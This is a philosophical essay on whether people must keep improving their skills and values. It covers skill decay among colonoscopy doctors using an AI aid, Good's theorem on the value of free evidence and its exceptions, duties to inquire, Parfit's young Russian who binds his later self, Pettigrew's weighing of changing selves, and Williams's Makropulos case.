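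These results also don't imply that a person must keep improving. Suppose a nurse loses 10 points of a 100-point skill in any year when she doesn't use it, and a week's refresher course restores them. She has a good reason to take the course every year, but she could do so for her whole career without ever scoring above 100. Many people don't need a course, because their work gives them enough practice, as it seems to have done for the German workers who often used their literacy and numeracy.

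But a person can also lose part of a skill while apparently using it every day. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, or camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it.

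The margin of error on that six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use the system, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way, and there is a little evidence to the contrary. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors is a very small sample, and learners may gain from help that makes experts less watchful.

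If the Polish result holds up, it suggests that a skill can weaken when something else does the part that requires attention. Something similar might happen with virtue. A father whose wife always notices first when their daughter is unhappy may become worse at noticing, even though he loves the girl as much as before and spends as much time with her. He could probably recover by paying attention himself, without having to become more perceptive than he used to be.

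## The agent who is offered free evidence

A person may be able to keep her skills and virtues without improving them, but refusing to learn could still be irrational. Suppose an agent has to make a choice and can first look at some relevant evidence for free. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that if she is rational by the usual standard, she can never expect to do worse by looking. His proof applies to any such agent that wants things and is unsure how to get them, including a nonhuman one that never forgets or gets bored.

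Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains it with Ayer's example of a racehorse called Eclipse. The horse has a 60% chance of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, but a 30% chance once everything else the bettor knows about the race is included. Some philosophers thought that a probability is just a relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view both figures are correct, and Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. Good answered that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well, and often better. Frank Ramsey had proved a version of this in the 1920s without publishing it, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

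### Good's theorem

Good assumes that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, which means she chooses the act whose possible outcomes have the highest average value to her, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumes that she updates by conditionalization. When she learns *E*, her new probability for any claim *H* is the one she previously gave *H* on the supposition that *E* is true, which is P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H* and *E*) / P(*E*). Suppose a doctor thinks that 20% of her patients have a fever and that 10% have both a fever and a certain infection. If all she learns about a patient is that he has a fever, she should think it 50% likely that he has the infection.

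Suppose a student can sell ice cream in the park tomorrow (act A) or work a shift in a café (act B). Selling ice cream is worth 10 to her if the day is sunny (S) and nothing if it isn't, while the café is worth 6 whatever the weather. She thinks S has a probability of 0.5. She can choose now, or she can first read a forecast that is always right.

| | S is true | S is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
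| A: sell ice cream | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B: work in the café | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Read the forecast, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8 |

If she chooses now, she compares the averages of A and B and takes the café, which gives her 6. If she reads the forecast, she can take the better act in each column, which gives her an average of 8. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, use a table of this kind to explain the general proof, which compares the average of the best results with the best of the averages. It has four steps:

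1. Let P(*e*) be the agent's present probability that she will find *e*, and let U(*a* | *e*) be the expected utility of act *a* if *e* is what she finds.
2. Without looking, the expected utility of an act is its average over all the possible findings. Let *d* be the act with the highest average. If she chooses now, she does *d* and expects Σ P(*e*) U(*d* | *e*).
3. If she looks and finds *e*, she does whatever is then best. This must be at least as good as *d*, because she can still choose *d*. So max U(*a* | *e*) ≥ U(*d* | *e*).
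4. This holds for every finding. Multiplying both sides by P(*e*) and adding up the results gives Σ P(*e*) max U(*a* | *e*) ≥ Σ P(*e*) U(*d* | *e*). The left side is what she expects if she looks, and the right side is what she expects if she doesn't.

The two sides are equal only if *d* would remain a best choice whatever she found. Conditionalization matters in the third step because it ensures that the act she considers best after finding *e* is the one she now thinks would be best if *e* turned up.

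The theorem concerns what she expects, so looking can still turn out badly. If the forecast is right only 80% of the time, she will sometimes go to the park on a wet day because of it and earn nothing when she could have earned 6. But before she reads the forecast, she has no reason to think it more likely to hurt her than to help her.

### What the evidence is worth

The perfect forecast raises the student's expected result from 6 to 8, so it is worth 2 to her. She should give up no more than 2 for it, whether in money, time or trouble. If she gave up 3, she would expect only 5 and would do better to go straight to the café.

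Evidence can also change her beliefs without being worth anything to her. Suppose the forecast is right with probability *r*, whatever the weather. After a forecast of sun, she gives sun a probability of *r*, so the park is worth 10*r* to her, and she prefers it to the café only if *r* is greater than 0.6. Above that point the forecast is worth 5*r* − 3, which is 1 when *r* is 0.8. A forecast that is right 55% of the time would change her opinion of the weather slightly, but she would work in the café anyway, so she has no practical reason to read it.

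Evidence also loses value as she becomes more certain. If she already thinks sun is 99% likely, she will choose the park and expect 9.9. A perfect forecast would raise this to 9.96, so it is worth only 0.06, which might not justify walking across the room to read it. Under Good's theorem, she therefore has a reason to learn only while she thinks it possible that some finding would change her choice, and that reason may be too weak to matter when such findings are very unlikely.

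### When looking changes the situation

Good's proof assumes that the evidence is free, which it isn't if gathering it changes the options the agent is choosing between. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to make sure it is, so it can't be used when it's needed.

Knowing something can have this effect too. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first read a summary that names the novel's murderer. She sensibly refuses, because the summary would spoil the novel. Bradley and Steele would say this evidence isn't free, because having it makes one of her options worse.

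In another case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, it is harder to argue that the evidence isn't really free. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick if you had no information about them, and has put a dollar in that box. A friend who saw this offers you a note saying where the dollar is, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you don't read it, you will pick a box on a whim and can expect to get the dollar. If you do read it, you will follow the note and have only a 90% chance. The note gives you good information, but it also stops you from making the uninformed choice that the psychologist predicted.

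Some theories of choice give a further reason not to look. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had done them. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Skyrms supposes that the predictor also offers you a look inside the closed box, and that her predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. If you followed evidential decision theory, you would probably refuse. You know that after looking you would take both the box and the $1,000 whatever you saw, so accepting the offer would be evidence that the box is empty. Good's theorem fails in this case because your acts are evidence about what is in the box, even though they have no effect on it.

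### Doubting your own judgement

Good also assumes that the agent is certain she will respond to the evidence properly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that a rational agent should not be certain of this, since she may know that people often misjudge evidence and that she is like other people.

Suppose the student has a probability *q* of misreading the perfect forecast and then choosing the worse act. If she misreads it on a sunny day, she works in the café and gets 6. On a wet day, she goes to the park and gets 0. A misreading therefore gives her 3 on average, while a correct reading gives her 8. If she looks, her expected payoff is 8(1 − *q*) + 3*q*, or 8 − 5*q*. This is at least 6 only when *q* is 0.4 or less. So she should still look even if she is a fairly careless reader, but if she would misread it half the time, she should ignore the forecast and go to the café.

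The margin can be much smaller when a mistake would lead her to take a larger risk. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a coin that may be biased. After seeing the first flip, she ought to think it 2/3 likely that the second will match. A small bet that it will match wins or loses $1, so it is worth about 33 cents on average. A large bet wins $2 or loses $10, so by her present estimate it loses $2 on average. She should not watch the first flip if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 7 chance that seeing it will make her overconfident and lead her to place the large bet, even if it would not in fact have done so.

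Neth also proves that, under two further assumptions, if an agent has any doubt about her updating, there is some possible choice in which she should refuse free evidence. This may explain why an investor avoids checking her shares every day when she knows that small falls make her sell, or why a patient declines a blood test when a slightly raised but normal result would worry her into further tests.

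Such doubts don't support a general policy of not learning. The investor has a reason to avoid daily prices, but not an annual statement that she can read calmly. Because people can learn to read evidence better, doubts about their judgement can also give them a reason to improve it. If the student misreads forecasts half the time because nobody taught her what the symbols mean, ten minutes with the key might bring *q* down to 0.1 and make the forecast worth 1.5.

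In a related exception, free evidence harms an agent who has not been careless. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* describes a clock without numerals whose single hand points in one of four directions, which we can number 1 to 4 clockwise. When the agent looks from where she stands, she can rule out only the direction opposite the true one. If the hand points to 1, she can't rule out 1, 2 or 4, so she thinks it 2/3 likely that the number is even, bets on "even" and loses. If it points to 2, she can't rule out 1, 2 or 3, so she bets on "odd" and loses. She loses wherever the hand points, but she would have refused both bets if she hadn't looked.

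The example assumes that she can't use the three directions she has left to work out the true one, because her evidence doesn't include the fact that it is her evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can be like this, but trying to judge a blurry shape at a distance is a similar experience.

### Caution about risk and about unknown odds

Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than expected utility theory allows. On her theory, we value an act by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability *p* instead of by *p* itself. A cautious agent might use *p*², so a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value.

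A student who is cautious in this way would still read a perfect forecast. She would be sure of at least 6 and have a 50% chance of 4 more, so reading it is worth 6 + 0.25 × 4, or 7. But suppose the forecast is right only 80% of the time. If it predicts sun, she will value the park at 0.64 × 10, or 6.4, and go there. Before she reads it, however, following the forecast gives her a 90% chance of at least 6 and a 40% chance of 10, which she values at 0.81 × 6 + 0.16 × 4, or 5.5. She prefers a certain 6 from the café, so she refuses a free forecast that an expected utility maximizer would value at 1.

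In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) report Buchak's view that relevant evidence nearly always brings some risk of leading you to choose a worse act than you otherwise would have. For an expected utility maximizer, the expected benefit always makes up for this risk, but for a cautious agent it may not. Buchak suggested that refusing evidence might then be practically rational but still a mistake if the aim is to find out the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that if caution about risk is rational, a person may be equally cautious about ending up with less accurate beliefs, and that this too can justify refusing evidence. They leave open whether avoiding evidence is sometimes fine or such caution is irrational.

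The cautious student's refusal looks odd, because she avoids the forecast only to stop herself from making a choice she would then consider reasonable. If she could trust herself to follow a plan, she could read the forecast and go to the café whatever it predicted, which would give her the same 6. Ye defends the general principle that an agent who is certain to follow the plan that was best beforehand never has a reason to prefer less evidence, since more evidence adds to the plans she can follow and takes none away. I find this persuasive, but it only helps people who can keep to a plan when they no longer agree with it.

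Bradley and Steele consider agents who don't have exact probabilities. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn, then draw a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the colors are divided, the chance of black is 50%, so the bet is worth 1 on average.

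Suppose you can find out which urn was selected by the coin toss. Once you know it is the left urn, for example, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. If you always judge an option by the worst it might be worth, you will refuse the bet and get nothing. Foreseeing this, you would pay 0.9 not to know which urn it is. That is hard to defend, since knowing which urn it is gives you no evidence about which colour is more likely.

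Bradley and Steele prefer a different rule, which excludes an option only if another is better on every probability the agent takes seriously. They prove that their rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits doing so. Anyone who thinks paying to remain ignorant is always irrational will find this too lenient, but Bradley and Steele note that earlier work shows no rule for imprecise probabilities does better.

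### Whether there is a duty to inquire

Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to gather evidence when doing so would help her get what she wants. It doesn't follow that she has a duty to gather evidence for the sake of believing well. Bradley and Steele distinguish the rule that one should base one's beliefs on all the evidence one has from the rule that one should seek more whenever it is free. Good tended to conflate the two. Many philosophers accept the first as a rule about belief but think the second is only practical advice.

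Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. Thorstad points out in *Inquiry and the epistemic* that the leading evidentialist Richard Feldman says the theory does not address how to conduct inquiry over time. Feldman considers that a moral or practical question. Suppose a man's grandmother taught him to put butter on burns, and he has never come across a reason to doubt it. An evidentialist can say that his belief is justified, even though he could have corrected it in a minute at any time in the last thirty years.

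Most of us would still trust him less about first aid once we knew this. Some epistemologists take such a loss of trust as a sign that he has broken a rule of good thinking, not only a moral or practical one. But we also trust an old map less, without thinking that it has broken any rule. To show that the man has broken one, we would have to say that he should have checked, which the evidentialist denies.

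*Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* takes the middle position that the man's belief is justified but he may have failed in a separate duty to get more evidence. This seems the most natural description of him. McWilliams (2023), in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, argues that even evidentialists may have to accept some duties to inquire, because people sometimes need to inquire to base a belief properly on evidence they already have. For example, an auditor may know three facts that together reveal a fraud without having connected them. This is a good reason for her to think harder, but it doesn't show that she must look for a fourth fact.

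Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued in 1998 for a stronger duty to gather evidence, deriving it from a more basic duty to believe truths. But there are far too many truths, and most of them don't matter. A man could spend his life learning the serial numbers of banknotes and believe more truths every day. Gilbert Harman warned in 1986 against filling one's mind with trivia, because time and memory are limited.

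The philosopher Mark Nelson argues that we have no positive duties about what to believe, because any experience supports endlessly many beliefs. Stapleford (2013), in *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence*, agrees that we probably never have a duty to add any particular belief, but thinks we can still have an imperfect duty like Kant's. For instance, a person might be required to aim at being well informed but be free to study birds instead of banking. This avoids Nelson's problem but not Kant's, since it is no easier to say how much knowledge is enough than to say how much talent is enough.

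Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that inquiring well can require us to ignore evidence. ("Zetetic" means "related to inquiry".) Suppose I stand outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. I could learn hundreds of things about the people walking past, but I would lose count. Friedman proposes that if you want to answer a question, you ought to take the necessary means to answering it. By this principle, I should not form beliefs about the passers-by. Yet under the usual rules about belief, I may form any belief for which I have excellent evidence. Friedman concludes that the principle conflicts with these rules, and suspects that we should revise the rules.

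Thorstad replies that the rules answer different questions. A lifeguard who sees a dozen swimmers in trouble may be right to pick the nearest one without further thought, because there is no time to compare them. She may still have had better reason to save someone else first, perhaps a weaker swimmer in view. In that case, she decided in the right way but made the wrong choice. Similarly, a belief about a passer-by might fit my evidence perfectly even though I should have been counting windows. This seems right, and it lets us keep the usual rules about belief without pretending that we should form every belief they allow.

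Friedman's principle applies only to someone who wants an answer. If I stop caring how many windows there are, I no longer have to count them. The woman of forty could say the same of every question she is asked, just as Kant's idle man could give up any aim that required training.

A defender of inquiry could answer that knowledge is worth having even when it has no other use. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes a version of Good's theorem that applies to this kind of value. In this version, which Graham Oddie proved in 1997, gathering evidence never lowers the accuracy you expect your beliefs to have, and very often raises it. One common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between your probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The student gives sun a probability of 0.5, so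 her inaccuracy is 0.25. If she reads a forecast that is right 60% of the time, her expected inaccuracy falls to 0.24. The forecast should therefore leave her slightly closer to the truth, even though it doesn't help her choose between the park and the café.

A person who values accuracy for its own sake has a reason to learn even when nothing she does depends on it. The theorem doesn't determine which subjects she should be accurate about. Campbell-Moore and Salow give counting blades of grass as an example of an inquiry with little value.

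### Useful questions and fixed values

Good's theorem does count against the forty-year-old woman's resolution to learn nothing. Over the next forty years she will have to make choices about her health, her savings and her friends, and she will be able to get some of the evidence she needs with almost no effort or expense. If her pension fund writes to offer her a choice between two plans, and she throws the letter away unread because of her resolution, she probably acts irrationally by her own standards. She could defend herself by saying that she would misread the letter or that no figures could change her mind, but she can't know in advance that either will be true of every letter she receives.

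But she can meet this objection by reading her post. The theorem gives her a reason to keep learning only as long as some answers might improve her choices enough to be worth finding out, so it gives her no reason to learn Greek if nothing she wants depends on it.

The values in the calculation also have to stay the same. The student gives the park 10 and the café 6 both before and after she reads the forecast. Neth states this assumption and sets aside cases where learning changes what a person wants. Suppose she could instead spend this evening at a free talk about old age. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it will persuade her to spend tomorrow with her grandmother, which she now values at only 2. By her present values, the talk would lower the expected value of tomorrow by 30% of the difference between 6 and 2, or 1.2, so she should stay away, just as she should if she expected to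 misread a forecast. But if she went and changed her mind, she might think the afternoon with her grandmother worth far more than either job, and be glad she hadn't relied on this calculation.

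## Parfit's young Russian, who fears losing his ideals

A student can stay home from a talk about old age if she suspects it would change what she values. If the change is likely to come anyway, a person can limit what her later self will be able to do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking for the land is only his "corrupted later self".

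His ideals do fade. In middle age he asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

### Whom the wife promised

Usually, a person who has received a promise can cancel it. Parfit allows for exceptions when something clouds that person's judgement. If you make a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, she may ignore you when you beg for one, because addiction is clouding your judgement. But the Russian is in his right mind, so he can cancel his wife's promise even though he told her in advance to ignore him. Similarly, if a general orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

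Parfit concludes that the wife can think herself still bound only if, in some sense, the man asking is not the man she promised. Parfit's view of personal identity allows this. He holds that a person's survival consists in physical and psychological continuity, and that there is no deeper fact about whether he is still the same person. When the psychological links, which include memories, intentions and traits of character, have become much weaker, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, as historians speak of Medieval and Tudor England. The wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married. It would then resemble a promise to a dead friend to look after his children, which nobody can now cancel.

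The story first appeared in *Later selves and moral principles*, where Parfit says that this view of identity makes such claims more plausible but does not entail them. He also calls the older man only a "later self" there, so the argument about promises doesn't depend on the man having become worse.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit treats the two selves as separate only when it suits the story. Parfit finds it plausible that a person can bind only his present self. If so, the young man had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. The wife is some twenty years older, so perhaps she too is a later self, whom the promise no longer binds. Beck suggests that she may now be a widow, since a marriage vow lasts only until death. More modestly, Beck points out that the husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories and other traits.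 She made her promise to the whole young man, so what remains of him may still have some right to release her.

These objections considerably weaken Parfit's argument, which requires the Russian to be two selves when he asks for release but one when he gives away the land. If he is one person throughout, as Schofield assumes, his wife needs some other reason to refuse him. The obvious reason is that his old ideals were better than his new ones.

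### The same promise from a worse man

Suppose the Russian has a neighbour of the same age who believes that peasants are fit only to be worked and flogged. The neighbour has watched his uncle become more lenient and fears that he will too. So he signs a document that will pass his estate to a brutal cousin if he ever tries to improve the peasants' lives, and he makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. Twenty years later, after going into the peasants' houses during a famine, he sees that he was wrong. By the standard he held at twenty-five, he too is a corrupted later self. If the Russian's wife is bound by her promise, the neighbour's wife seems equally bound by hers.

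The promise can also prevent changes that the socialist would welcome. Suppose he learns that peasants who receive land but no money for seed soon lose it to moneylenders, and he wants to set up a cooperative instead. His ideals haven't changed, but his wife has promised to refuse.

He could try to allow for this when he decides whether to bind himself. Suppose that, by his present ideals, revoking the gift for a selfish reason would lose its full value of 10, while revoking it for a good reason would gain 5. Let *c* be the chance that his reason will be selfish if he ever asks to revoke it. Binding himself then prevents an average loss of 10*c* and forgoes an average gain of 5(1 − *c*), so it is worthwhile only if *c* is more than 1/3. He may well think it is. But he is measuring gains only by his present ideals, and his neighbour could do the same sum and give no value to becoming kinder.

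Anyone who defends a duty to develop one's values therefore needs a way to tell improvement from drift and corruption. Without one, they can't explain why the neighbour should welcome his change of heart while the socialist should resist his.

### Asking the earlier self or the later self

The young Russian assumes that a change is an improvement only if he would approve of it now. Parfit offers some support for this when he discusses an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, risk and strong emotions, and expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If he had to give equal weight to all his present and future values, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass him in middle age. Parfit thinks giving them equal weight would be irrational, because the young man would be treating what he considers worthless as equal to what he considers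 justified. Expecting to grow wiser makes no difference, because if I can predict a particular future opinion and believe it will be better justified than my present one, I have in effect already adopted it.

This seems right about how to decide, since people have to act on the values they have. But it fails as a test of growth in the neighbour's case, because at twenty-five he would have despised the man he became. We could ask instead what he would have approved of after hearing the arguments for kindness. That helps if he had never heard them, but if he had already heard and dismissed them all, his improvement would still count as a decline.

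The later self has an advantage, because it has held both sets of values. Parfit agrees that we can usually ignore a desire we lost by changing our minds about what is worth wanting, but he makes an exception when we regard the change as a corruption. The later self may be the last to notice that kind of change. Parfit remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works, and presumably they are pleased with each edition.

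Later approval is especially weak evidence when the decision itself produced it. Pettigrew discusses a test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. A nudge passes if people approve of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out that a nudge can change people's values, and that people may approve of it only because of that change.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) gives a sadder example. Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had that child and no other, but this gladness would be no reason to go ahead.

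Regret can mislead too. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, could write a novel that meets her present standards. But writing it would improve her taste and raise those standards, so she would then wish she hadn't written it.

### How the change came about

Perhaps we should look at how a person's values changed rather than at who approves. Christine Korsgaard suggests one way to do this in her reply to Parfit, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She notes that philosophers' stories about lost identity often involve a mad surgeon who alters someone's character, and she thinks the stories would affect us differently if the person had chosen the change. A coward who has good reasons for wanting to be brave, and has an operation that makes him so, may remain himself even if he becomes very different, since it matters more that he initiated the change than that a surgeon carried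 it out.

Korsgaard's distinction explains what preserves identity rather than what makes values better, but it also helps to separate development from drift. The Russian's values drifted if he simply cared less about the peasants after twenty years of comfort, whereas he changed his mind if he reasoned his way out of socialism after reading its critics and running an estate. Parfit says that the ideals faded, which sounds more like drift.

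But people can also reason their way to worse values, like the juror whom a clever speaker turned against foreigners. The older Russian might answer every objection he can find and still conclude that some people are born to serve.

Conversely, a change that nobody chose may be good. For example, a harsh schoolmaster might become gentle with other people's children after losing his son. Korsgaard admits that someone who changes drastically after a tragedy is hard to classify, since the change is neither clearly imposed on him nor clearly his own work. A defender of the process standard could plausibly say that the schoolmaster learned through grief how much a child can matter, and so was responding to a reason. But if he had become more cruel, we would say that grief had damaged him. We tell the two cases apart partly by judging that gentleness is better than cruelty, so we are no longer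 judging the change only by the process that produced it.

### Whether the new values are better

A simpler view may be that values improve when they come closer to the truth about what is valuable. If peasants matter as much as landlords, the neighbour improved and the socialist got worse, regardless of what either of them thought at any age. This fits what most people mean by improvement.

This standard is hard to apply because the young socialist and the cynic he becomes can both accept it, and each will say that it favours him. Neither can check this independently of his own beliefs. Parfit considers a sceptic who asks why I should assume that I am more likely to be right now than I will be later. Parfit replies that if this doubt is serious, it applies to other people as well, so I should give equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as I am, not just to my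 own past and future values. This is useful advice for the Russian, who could ask some peasants, or an honest man who gave up socialism, before he binds himself.

Sometimes neither the old values nor the new ones are better. From the age of seven to twenty-four, Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet. He later lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. We cannot judge this change by a standard that covers only improvement and decline, and a duty to improve one's values gave him no reason to make the change or resist it.

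The truth standard can also be too lenient. Suppose a hypnotist gives the cruel neighbour the right opinion of peasants overnight. The neighbour's values are now better, but he can't say why he holds them, and another hypnotist could reverse them tomorrow. He has not developed as he would have by visiting the peasants' houses and understanding what he saw.

So the truth standard gives the best account of what improvement is, but a person who develops his values must also come to see why the new ones are better. For someone who can't be sure of the truth, how the change happened is often the best evidence. This suggests the Russian should have asked his wife for a different promise. She might agree to revoke the document only if he can explain what changed his mind and still wants the land a year later. She would have to judge his explanation by her own values, and a clever man might deceive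 her. But she could refuse him if he had merely grown fond of his income, and help him if he had learned about the moneylenders.

### Choosing before one understands

The wife judges a change that has already happened, but someone who tries to develop her values has to choose beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that it can be impossible to make such a choice in the usual way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that some experiences both teach a person what something is like, which she couldn't have known otherwise, and change her deepest preferences. Paul's main example is a woman deciding whether to become a parent. She can't work out how much she would value having a child because she doesn't know what it would be like. She also doesn't know whether to rely on her current preferences or the ones a child would give her.

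Several philosophers reply that the woman can know more than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman mentions people who helped to bring up a much younger sibling. Nomy Arpaly blames poor imagination, and gives the example that most people have never considered that coffee drunk by a giraffe would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. These replies make the first problem less serious but don't affect the second. Even if the woman knew exactly how devoted she would become, she could still ask why that should count now, when she would rather travel.

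Paul's own answer, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, is that the woman should instead decide by asking whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like, good or not. She can answer that question, but a wish to discover things doesn't distinguish growth from corruption. The young Russian could discover what it is like to live on rents and not care about the peasants, but that would be a poor reason to let his ideals go.

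Agnes Callard thinks both the problem and this answer put too much weight on a single decision. In *Proleptic Reasons*, she describes people who set out to appreciate classical music before they can hear much in it. She uses the word "aspiration" for the long effort to acquire a value. *Aspiration*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, mentions a student who works to stay awake in a music appreciation class. If the student listened only to pass the course, she would fully understand her reason, but it would be the wrong one for loving music. The right reason is the value of the music itself, which she can't yet properly appreciate.

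Callard's solution is that the student acts on a proleptic reason, which anticipates a value she only partly grasps. She knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. In another review, *Aspiration*, Thomason stresses that such reasons are provisional. As the student hears more, she better understands why she is listening, and her vague respect for music can become love of a particular quartet. Callard concludes that we can't derive the student's reason from her existing desires by reasoning well about how to satisfy them, because she is learning to want something new.

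If Callard is right, it can be rational to develop values that one's present values don't recommend. This matters for the woman of forty, who could dismiss most arguments for learning by appealing to what she wants now. But unlike her, the student already feels that something is missing. Callard's account shows how someone who wants to care about more can act reasonably, but it doesn't show that a contented person has to want to care about more.

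*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* questions even the account of the student, arguing that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire to do it. Many people learn to love music by enjoying one song and wanting another, and their reasons need no special name. The harder cases are those of people who persist before they enjoy anything.

Aspiration differs from drift because an aspirant is trying to see something more clearly, but it can still lead to corruption. A gang recruit may feel sick at his first beating, think this shows that he doesn't yet appreciate toughness, and work hard to overcome the feeling. He too acts for a value he only partly grasps, and he becomes a worse person the more he succeeds.

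### Weighing the values of different selves

Richard Pettigrew treats the problem as one of fair representation. He compares a person to a company made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its current chief executive. He argues that she should make decisions using her present beliefs about what will happen, but value each outcome by a weighted average of how much her different selves value it.

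Suppose the Russian can either give the land away or keep it and use some of the rent to build schools. Let *w* be the weight of his earlier self and 1 − *w* the weight of his later self.

| | Value to earlier self | Value to later self | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 10 | 0 | 10*w* |
| Keep the land and build schools | 4 | 8 | 8 − 4*w* |

Giving the land away wins only if 10*w* is greater than 8 − 4*w*, so *w* must exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, giving the land away averages 5 and building schools averages 6, so he should build schools. The result also depends on measuring both selves' values on one scale. If the later self cares twice as intensely, so that the 8 becomes 16, giving the land away wins only if the earlier self's weight exceeds 8/11.

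Pettigrew rejects giving equal weight to an agent's past, present and future selves, because doing so can make it rational to adopt whatever values are easiest to satisfy. Suppose an activist can make an oppressive society a little better, which all three selves would value at 4. Or she can leave it as it is and come to like it, which her past and present selves would value at 2 and her contented future self at 9. Equal weights favor the second option, because its average is 13/3 and the first option's is 4. Pettigrew finds it intolerable that she should choose to value oppression when she could have reduced it.

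Pettigrew gives more weight to selves that are closely connected to the present one, such as by shared memories or similar values. In one example, Fernando can irrevocably promise a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects to want the money for his children when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should make the promise. The more strongly the older Fernando would object, the more his values differ from his present ones, and the less weight they get.

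Past selves can count too, particularly if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music before she suddenly came to prefer physics. She gave up time with friends to practise and study, and the studying won her a place to read physics. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her old ambition some weight when friends invite her to join a band. By the same reasoning, the older Russian might owe something to the young socialist if he still benefits from what the young man gave up.

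Pettigrew does not fix the weights exactly. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short statement of the theory, accepts that our duties to our other selves leave a lot of room for choice. In the Russian's case, the permitted weights may easily fall on either side of 4/7. The older man would also set the weights by how close each self is to him, and could reach the opposite answer. The legal document settles their disagreement in favour of whichever self came first.

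Weighting selves by similarity also counts against growth. Suppose the woman of forty values staying as she is at 6, and would still do so at sixty if she didn't change. She values a life of further learning at only 4, because she would dislike the effort. But if she kept learning, by sixty she would care about things she now finds dull, and would value that life at 9. With equal weights, learning averages 6.5, which is higher than the 6 for staying as she is. If her later self gets a weight of only 1/3, because her values would be so different, the average for learning drops to about 5.7, which is below 6. The more her values would change, the less her later satisfaction counts, even if they would change for the better. Pettigrew suggests that we might give no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as a love of oppression. That would deal with the case of the cruel neighbour, but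 it wouldn't change the result for this woman, because neither her present values nor her later ones are impermissible.

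## Elina Makropulos, who has lived 342 years

On Pettigrew's theory, a person's later self counts for less the further its values move from her present ones. After twenty years, the difference may matter only for a few decisions. After several centuries, she may no longer care about anything she cares about now, or she may care about the same things but have grown tired of them all. Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would lead to one of these two results, and that nobody has reason to want either.

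Williams's example comes from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Elina Makropulos is a singer whose father, the physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tried out an elixir of life on her. It has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years, so she is now 342. She has become bored and cold, and says that singing and silence are the same in the end. Another dose would give her three more centuries, but she refuses it and dies. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) report Connie Rosati's finding that Elina is actually 337 and looks thirty-odd. They add that Williams was also 42 when he gave the lecture.

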